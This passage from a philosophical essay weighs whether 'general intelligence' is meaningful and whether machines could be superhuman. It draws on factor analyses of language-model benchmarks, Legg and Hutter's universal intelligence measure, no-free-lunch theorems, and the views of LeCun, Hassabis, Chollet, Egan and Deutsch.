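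A summary can predict as well as a cause can. For example, a student's average grade predicts later results without producing them. Whether *g* is a cause or a summary affects how ability could be raised. If *g* is a single cause, strengthening it should improve every ability at once, whereas if mutualism is right, progress has to start with particular abilities and spread to others.

Researchers have also found general factors in mice, dogs, orangutans and deer. These studies compare animals of the same species. A general factor in dogs helps explain why some dogs solve more problems than others, but it doesn't show whether a clever dog is smarter than a dull orangutan.

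### Factor analyses of language models

The AI studies test models instead of people, and they replace psychological tests with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic", because three factors explained the scores better than one. The three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor. The factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could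 still underlie all three.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in humans. One reason is that an AI model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good battery for humans, and none of them measured spatial ability.

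The two psychologists had expected the models to show four narrower factors, matching divisions in human ability, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise the models acquired in training.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that three principal components captured about 97% of the variance in benchmark scores. They interpreted the first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, as general capability. According to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, this component alone captured about 80% of the variance. The other two components emphasised mathematics and programming.

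These early studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they tested different models and used a narrow set of benchmarks, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a framework for evaluating AI. Later studies, with newer models and harder tests, have mostly found one dominant factor. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

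In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor gave much the same order as the leaderboard's average. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth by the general factor, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by the general factor. The general factor was therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones, but a claim that one model was the smartest would have depended on how the researchers adjusted for other influences on the scores.

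### Epoch AI's index and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that gives each model one number for its capabilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a positive number for how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and more than 50% when its capability is greater.

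A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that share no benchmark, because other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, how much ability a ten-point step represents depends on modelling assumptions, a point *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes.

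The method assumes a single dimension, so the evidence for one is how well the index predicts models' results, not the fact that the index exists. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete (on a logarithmic scale). Ho and colleagues grant that one number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and the index did worse on some specialised tests. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

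In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of models' benchmark scores captured about half of the variance, and all its large weights were positive. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. It favoured models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This matches Anthropic's focus at the time on coding and on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks step by step. A company's priorities can therefore give its models a recognisable profile even when one dimension dominates the scores.

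### Why one dimension dominates

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the others, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The dispute about human *g* is similar, except that the contingent explanation for AI places the common cause outside the models, in their developers' budgets and plans.

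Model size and release date are obvious candidates for such an outside cause. Developers have built larger models over time and improved their training in many areas at once, so almost any two tests will correlate highly across a collection that runs from old, small models to new, large ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures.

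Krakauer measured how much models' release dates contribute to the general factor. In 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, it still accounted for 77%. It would account for 20% if the five tests were unrelated. So even among models of the same age, those that are unusually good at one thing tend to be unusually good at others.

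Kearns did a similar analysis for model size, using 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Kearns also found a dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance and argued that it was largely a stand-in for size. Another analysis, which included size and related ability to scores by an S-shaped curve, split this factor into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But Kearns got almost the same split with the curve alone, so the curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

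Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance, but among those released from September 2024 it explained 64%. The later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a change. Krakauer also reports that after the general component was removed from the five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This pattern is mostly a result of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. The remaining correlations must then average roughly −0.25, whether or not the models have specialised.

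The choice of benchmarks can also produce a dominant component. Suppose a battery has nine mathematics tests that correlate with one another at 0.8 and a cooking test that correlates with none of them. The first component accounts for 74% of the variance but contains no information about cooking. Real batteries are less lopsided, and in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* every benchmark was strongly related to the common factor. The paper nevertheless treats this as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing, and offers tests of more basic and distinct abilities.

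A better way to tell the two explanations apart is to improve one ability and see what happens to the rest. The existing evidence of this kind is mixed. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models scored reliably higher on the general factor, which fits the deep explanation. But models tuned to follow instructions scored higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and lower on the one specific to a benchmark of informal reasoning. Both findings come from comparing existing models rather than from controlled experiments, so other differences between the models may be responsible.

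Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. If the contingent explanation is right, AI systems could still keep improving at almost everything, but developers would have to pay for each improvement.

On either explanation, the abilities of today's language models are correlated, so someone who knows a model's scores on a few benchmarks can usually make a good guess about the others. This is a problem for pluralists who expect progress in one area to be unrelated to progress elsewhere. It also weakens the premise that any single-number comparison of minds must be arbitrary, at least for language models on tasks that resemble existing benchmarks.

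### Humans and machines on the same scale

Correlations between tests depend on how scores vary within a group, not on the group's average scores. For example, three hypothetical models might score 95, 97 and 99 on geometry, where people average 70, and 5, 7 and 9, respectively, on planning a dinner party, where people average 80. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the differences between the models, even though every model is far better than people at geometry and far worse at planning dinner parties. A strong general factor in AI is therefore compatible with the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict.

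A factor analysis also misses whatever all members of a group share. Nearly all adults can recognise their own kitchen, so this ability adds nothing to human *g*, although a machine might lack it. Similarly, if every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, this ability would drop out of the AI factor. Scores on that factor could keep rising from one model to the next while the weakness remained.

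The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people on Ho and colleagues' scale by treating groups of humans as additional AI models. With all the benchmarks included, average humans ranked as more capable than experts in technical fields. Most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for people and have been hard for AI models. The method estimates difficulty mainly from the models' results, so passing these tests greatly raised people's estimated capability.

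The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, leaving mainly technical and scientific ones. This produced a more sensible order, with average humans at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. These figures are rough, since most groups of people had scores on only two to four benchmarks. Missing data also explains part of the odd result from the full set. When the lab filled some gaps with estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans.

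More data would not solve the underlying problem, however. A person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where objects are in a room, but a language model may solve the first and fail the second. Suppose people score 95% on a test of spatial puzzles and 40% on a chemistry exam, while a model scores 40% on the puzzles and 95% on the exam. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a score above 50% means that capability exceeds difficulty. The people's scores therefore imply that the exam is harder than the puzzles, while the model's scores imply the opposite, so no set of capability and difficulty values can fit both.

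A factor can rank language models against one another without showing where humans would fall in the ranking. To find out whether a model is superhuman, researchers have to compare it with people on the tasks themselves.

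## General intelligence and universal intelligence

The tests discussed so far all consist of tasks that people chose. One way to avoid favouring human interests is to count every task that a computer program could set. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, found a common core in "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula.

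### Legg and Hutter's measure

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess fits this pattern, with the position on the board as the observation and a reward for winning. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to find out from the rewards. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

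Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum Σ runs over all environments μ that meet two conditions. A computer must be able to calculate how the environment behaves, including the odds of any chance events, and its rewards must never add up to more than 1. The agent π can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, whether a program follows it or a person pushing buttons. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

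*K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself. The environment's weight is 2^(−*K*(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

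There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Most people would call 10 the intelligent answer, and under the simplicity weighting an agent that prefers simple patterns gets more reward on average.

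Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a simple learner and a chess program. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the numbers readable.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press two buttons alternately | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Predict a biased coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Play chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

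With equal weights, the chess program would score higher, with a total of 1.5 to the learner's 1.4. But the formula gives the learner 0.8/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.26, and the chess program about 0.12.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess. A learner that also remembers the previous step ranks higher, and one that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, ranks highest. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

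No program can compute *K* for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score from a random sample of environments, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that building a practical test is not straightforward.

On this measure, a mind is superhuman if it scores higher than a human, which is a definite condition even though nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter suspected that the human score might not be very high, even compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. But a high score doesn't guarantee skill at the tasks people care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that people wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Because AIXI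 starts with no knowledge of Earth, an ordinary self-driving system would drive better, though it would do worse in almost every other environment.

### The choice of reference machine

The formula contains no list of human interests, but it does depend on a choice of programming language, or more precisely of universal Turing machine, because that choice affects the length of a program. Legg and Hutter call the chosen machine the *reference machine*. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. That change is small for a long string, but each extra bit of *K* halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

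Suppose another machine has chess built in, so that the chess environment takes 1 bit to describe and the other two take 5 and 6. The learner's score falls to about 0.08 and the chess program's rises to about 0.51, which reverses their ranking.

Hutter himself later helped show how serious this is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any behaviour a computer can carry out, however stupid, scores as close to the maximum as you like on some reference machine. In their example, an agent that does nothing scores near the maximum because the reference machine has a very short program for an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives no reward ever again. This environment gets most of the weight, so almost any agent that acts scores badly.

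The choice of reference machine can also give AIXI a very low intelligence score. Suppose AIXI, built with one machine, would begin by pressing the left button. Another machine can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which pressing left first leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first move leads to the maximum. Measured with this second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that presses the right button first scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, because a sceptic can always devise an environment that favours the other agent.

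Defenders of the measure can reply that these machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter foresaw the problem and suggested allowing only machines with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would change the scores of highly intelligent agents very little. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation does not converge. One could instead allow only machines that have a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

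Another proposal is to require symmetry between reward and punishment, so that an agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the same score with a minus sign. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats this symmetry as a possibly desirable property of the reference machine. Requiring it would exclude some machines but leave many others. A symmetric machine could still give a high weight to chess, for example, if it gave the same weight to chess with the rewards reversed.

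*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that dependence on the machine may be an advantage. If there are many kinds of intelligence, one can measure each by choosing a suitable machine. For example, one could measure chess intelligence with a machine that has short programs for chess. This makes the measure more useful, but it also means accepting the pluralists' main point, because the measure no longer yields a single ranking of minds.

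Some critics also reject the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter have therefore shown that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning without reference to humans, once somebody has chosen a reference machine, but they have not refuted the premise that every weighting is arbitrary.

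### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more radical objection is that no learner can be better than another in general, whatever the formula. It relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

Suppose a bush has three berries, and each is either sweet or sour. A learner tastes two of them and guesses whether the third is sweet. There are eight possible bushes, each corresponding to a yes-or-no function on three inputs. Of three possible learners, the copier guesses that the third berry is like the second, the contrarian guesses the opposite, and the optimist always guesses sweet.

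| Berry 1 | Berry 2 | Berry 3 | Copier | Contrarian | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Sweet | Sweet | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Sweet | Sweet | Sour | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Sweet | Sour | Sweet | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Sweet | Sour | Sour | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sour | Sweet | Sweet | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Sour | Sweet | Sour | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Sour | Sour | Sweet | Wrong | Right | Right |
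| Sour | Sour | Sour | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no other method would do better. Whatever the first two berries taste like, exactly two of the eight bushes match, and their third berries taste different, so any guess is right for only one of them. The general theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs. If all possible functions are weighted equally, every learner does on average exactly as well as random guessing on the cases it hasn't seen.

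The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner is best when all problems are weighted equally. But weighting them equally already assumes that experience is useless. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) likewise argues that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

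The result changes if some kinds of bush are more common than others. Suppose 30% of bushes have only sweet berries, 30% have only sour ones, and the six mixed kinds share the remaining 40% equally. The copier is now right 73% of the time, the optimist 50% and the contrarian 27%. The copier still fails on the same kinds of bush, but those kinds are now rarer.

However, some structure in the world is not enough to show which learner is better. If every bush were mixed, and the six mixed kinds were equally common, the contrarian would be right two times in three and the copier one time in three. Wolpert (2020) stresses this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, arguing that anyone who prefers one learner to another is relying on an assumption about which problems are likely, though he doesn't recommend weighting all problems equally. Even choosing whichever method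 did best on a trial run relies on such an assumption. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the one that did worst works equally well.

There is evidence that real problems share a useful kind of structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed that programs can compress the correct answers in many real datasets, which is almost never possible for random ones. They also trained neural networks designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays, arranged as if they were pictures. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. They conclude that a flexible learner biased towards simple answers can do well in many unrelated fields. General neural networks have since replaced many of the specialised programs that researchers once wrote for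 images and language.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Lattimore and Hutter proved that when simpler problems are more likely, some learner beats random guessing, but they call their result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider the related problem of searching for the best option. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, the no-free-lunch theorem for search holds only if shuffling the values of the options always gives another problem in the set. They think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. In a real landscape, for example, neighbouring points tend to have similar heights, and a random shuffle would destroy that pattern.

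The theorem also applies to humans. Averaged over all possible functions, a person does no better than a lizard or random guessing. People still learn more than lizards in the actual world, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that learns more than people.

### Hoel's no-free-lunch principle

In 2017 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the idea to argue against superintelligence in an essay he later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel recognises that the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, so he doesn't rely on it directly. He proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, engineering and intelligence, according to which adapting a system to do one thing makes it worse at something else.

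Hoel asks readers to imagine a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest organism living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature could not exist, even though we can define it. He thinks the same is true of superintelligence, because no single brain or network can play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and plan world domination.

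Kelly's Swiss Army knife and the superorganism both set the wrong standard, since a superhuman machine only has to beat humans. The fair comparison would be an organism that outdoes one species in nearly everything that species does, which is far less absurd. Hoel's list also sets too high a standard by using the word "perfect", because no human plays perfect Go.

His principle also overlooks that a trade-off is unavoidable only for a system that is already as good as its resources allow. A reader commenting on the essay observes that a program can be useless at everything, so it can improve at one task without getting worse at another. Humans may be far from the limit too. The reader adds that an AI could accept different trade-offs from ours, such as giving up the ability to throw stones at mammoths for better stock market predictions.

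Hoel supported his principle by pointing to the AI of the time. Networks trained for one task usually did badly at others, and no program did well across a wide range of video games. In a later note, he accepts that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But if his principle allows one machine to match people at all tasks, it is unclear why it would rule out a slightly better one. The principle implies that intelligence has limits, but not that those limits are near human ability.

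### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said "We suck" at chess, because playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and our brains lack the memory for it.

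Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. (Egan makes a similar appeal to Turing universality.) He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the 747.

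Like Kelly and Egan, LeCun and Hassabis were mostly answering different questions. LeCun was talking about how well people perform with the brains and time they have, and Hassabis about what they could learn without those limits. Both claims could be true, and neither implies that machines can't surpass us.

### Specialised humans, superhuman machines

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general: an ordinary educated person can do many things, and people can train for almost any task. They think both reasons are circular, because each uses the range of human abilities as the standard of generality, which humans meet by definition.

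Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. Carlsen is far better than other people but much worse than the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made us good at tasks that mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing, and left us poor at many others.

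They reply to Hassabis that they haven't confused the two terms, because humans have neither general nor universal intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, limited memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

The fraction is certainly tiny. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. But most of these functions have no pattern, and the only way to learn one is to memorise about a million answers. Failing to do that is hardly a serious gap in human intelligence, and machines can't find a pattern in these functions either. Chess is better evidence of a gap, because it has plenty of structure and machines exploit it far better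 than we do.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is not feasible. They add that an agent with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost none for each. This second argument doesn't follow from the theorem. It also assumes that the tasks need equal shares, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights shrink rapidly as environments become more complex. And a measure can be useful even if nothing can achieve the maximum score.

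Their case for specialisation is stronger as practical advice. They cite DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that one problem. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for capacity. They therefore doubt that a machine built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at predicting protein shapes, unless it contained specialised parts. A superhuman machine could well have such parts.

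None of this makes them sceptical about superhuman performance. They want the field to replace the goal of general intelligence with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't do. This is at least as ambitious as superhuman intelligence in Bostrom's sense, although they would accept a collection of specialist systems. LeCun's other complaint, that people who predict general intelligence within a year or two are deluded, is about timing and the limits of language models.

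If humans are as specialised as LeCun believes, they should be easier to surpass, because a species with large blind spots is further from the limit of what any mind could do. In chess, machines are far better than the best human players, even though people have competed at it for centuries. The argument that humans aren't general is therefore a poor reason to doubt that machines could be superhuman, and if anything it is a reason to think they could be.

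### Efficiency at learning new skills

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They acknowledge that this is close to the definition the AI researcher François Chollet gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Goldfeder and colleagues object to calling this "general", and to Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

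To be superhuman by Chollet's definition of intelligence, a machine would have to master unfamiliar tasks with less experience than people need, after allowing for what each knew beforehand. Skill alone is not enough. Suppose a program needs ten million practice games to play as well as a person does after ten thousand. With more practice it may become superhuman at the game, but it has learned a thousand times less efficiently than the person. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners, since slow ones miss early rewards, but it doesn't allow for prior knowledge. An agent with a gigantic table of ready-made answers would therefore do very well on it.

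Prior knowledge is difficult to account for. A language model may learn a new board game from one page of rules, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. A person brings a childhood of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. Whether the model learned the game more efficiently than the person depends on how much of each one's background counts as experience and how much as prior knowledge.

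Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to limit the role of prior knowledge. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model, which had trained on many of the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. A high score shows that a machine can solve new puzzles of this kind, but comparing its efficiency with a human's also requires measuring how much practice and computation it used.

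## Greg Egan's threshold of abstract reasoning

A machine that learns more efficiently than people will master new things sooner, but people might still master the same things eventually. Greg Egan's threshold claim is that people could eventually understand whatever such a machine understands.

### The aliens and the notebook

In an interview with the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford, published in the magazine *Aurealis* in August 2009, Egan said that humans have crossed a threshold that "in a certain sense" puts them on an equal footing with any other being who has mastered abstract reasoning. Blackford had brought up Freud's remark that science keeps demoting humanity. Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that we are animals, and Freud believed he had shown that we don't even control our own minds. Egan called Freud "an appalling pseudo-scientist"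 but agreed that minds arise from natural processes. He thought, though, that the threshold limits how far the demotions can go.

Egan drew an analogy with two computers he had owned, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. Because of Turing universality, each could do any calculation the other could. He could program the Amiga to do anything the iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so it would take about 280,000 of them to match a 250-gigabyte hard disk.

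Egan suggested that other beings might think faster or have more facts at hand, but would rely on "the same basic set of general-purpose tools" as we do. He believed we could understand even what billion-year-old aliens had to tell us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any computer that can perform a few basic operations can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
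2. Something similar is true of minds that have mastered abstract reasoning and the things they can understand.
3. So such minds differ in speed and in their store of facts, but not in what they can come to understand.

The first premise is a result in computer science, but the second is a guess, and Egan presented it as one: "I suspect that something broadly similar applies to minds".

Even if Egan is right, a machine could still be superhuman by being much faster than people. The threshold claim rules out only qualitative superiority, an advantage in understanding that extra time and memory would not give a human. Later in the interview, Egan explicitly allowed for superhuman intelligence. Some transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, had proposed writing a program that makes itself cleverer until it is practically omnipotent. Egan said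 that this "doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic", but that people who had convinced themselves it was overwhelmingly likely were "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

### Egan's other remarks and his fiction

Egan gave Blackford another reason to think that difficult ideas are within reach. When scientists work with "advanced" concepts, he said, they are mostly doing fairly simple things with unfamiliar ideas. On this view, a hard subject is a long series of ordinary steps. Egan pointed out that many card games have more complex rules than tensor calculus, the mathematics behind Einstein's theory of gravity.

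In a 1998 interview, Egan told Carlos Pavón that computers would be as conscious as people once they had the same built-in tools, flexibility and breadth of education, which might take a century or more. In 2009 he told David Conyers that he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become incomprehensible to us. He preferred to stress that people in different eras want much the same things. But he also told Blackford that we might struggle to relate to the experience of most people in the future. That is compatible with the threshold claim, since a person can understand how a bat navigates without knowing how it feels.

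Egan was harsher in 2011, in comments on the blog of the mathematician John Baez, who had interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky. Egan accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of contriving probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" to make their own projects look more valuable than anything else. He also wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments about the dangers and benefits of AI were just appeals to intuition, "as indeed are the counter-arguments", which presumably include Egan's own second premise.

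His fiction often takes the threshold for granted. Egan explained in *The Big Idea* that *Incandescence* (2008) grew out of the notion that a civilisation with no steam engines, electric lights or tradition of astronomy could discover general relativity. In *Permutation City* (1994), a character who lives as software studies the brain for 67 years and finally understands, to his own satisfaction, how consciousness works. According to *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, a review of a 2024 story by Egan, an aside in *Schild's Ladder* (2002) mentions a fictional result that beyond the human kind of general intelligence there is only more speed and memory.

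The reviewer finds it odd that "Death and the Gorgon" ends by mocking people who expect computers to become omnipotent. In Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), a peaceful society of software minds thinks 800 times faster than the humans who still have bodies, and the reviewer observes that it could easily have destroyed them in a war. So a writer can believe in the threshold and still imagine minds far more powerful than ours.

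### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends a stronger version of the claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people *universal explainers*, who can come to explain anything that has an explanation. For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to alter without spoiling it. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter and also implies that Australia has summer when Europe has winter. The Greek myth in which winter comes because Persephone must return to the underworld would work just as well with different gods and a different quarrel, so it explains very little.

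Deutsch rejects the suggestion that some other intelligence could understand things that we can't. If its advantage is speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers and notes, as we already do. If its advantage is of some other kind, he argues, part of the world is inexplicable to us whatever we do, and believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

Egan and Deutsch both appeal to the universality of computers. Egan reasons by analogy from what computers can calculate to what minds can understand. Deutsch starts from the conviction that reason can explain the world, and uses universality to show that the brain's hardware is no obstacle. He also goes further than Egan, concluding that there can't be a superhuman mind, only the human kind of thinking done faster and with more memory. But a mind like that could outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks, so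 Deutsch is denying only qualitative superiority.

His comparison with the supernatural is unconvincing. No chimpanzee will ever grasp the explanation of the tides, but the tides aren't supernatural. Likewise, a fact could have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and ours can't. Deutsch would answer that humans create explanations and chimpanzees don't. But that answer assumes that anyone who can explain some things can explain everything, which is the point in dispute.

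### From calculating to understanding

Blackford posted the passage about the aliens on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) and invited discussion. The biologist Athena Andreadis replied that Egan was formally correct about computers. She added that conscious minds might be equally able to understand things and still think in fundamentally different ways, depending on their bodies and surroundings.

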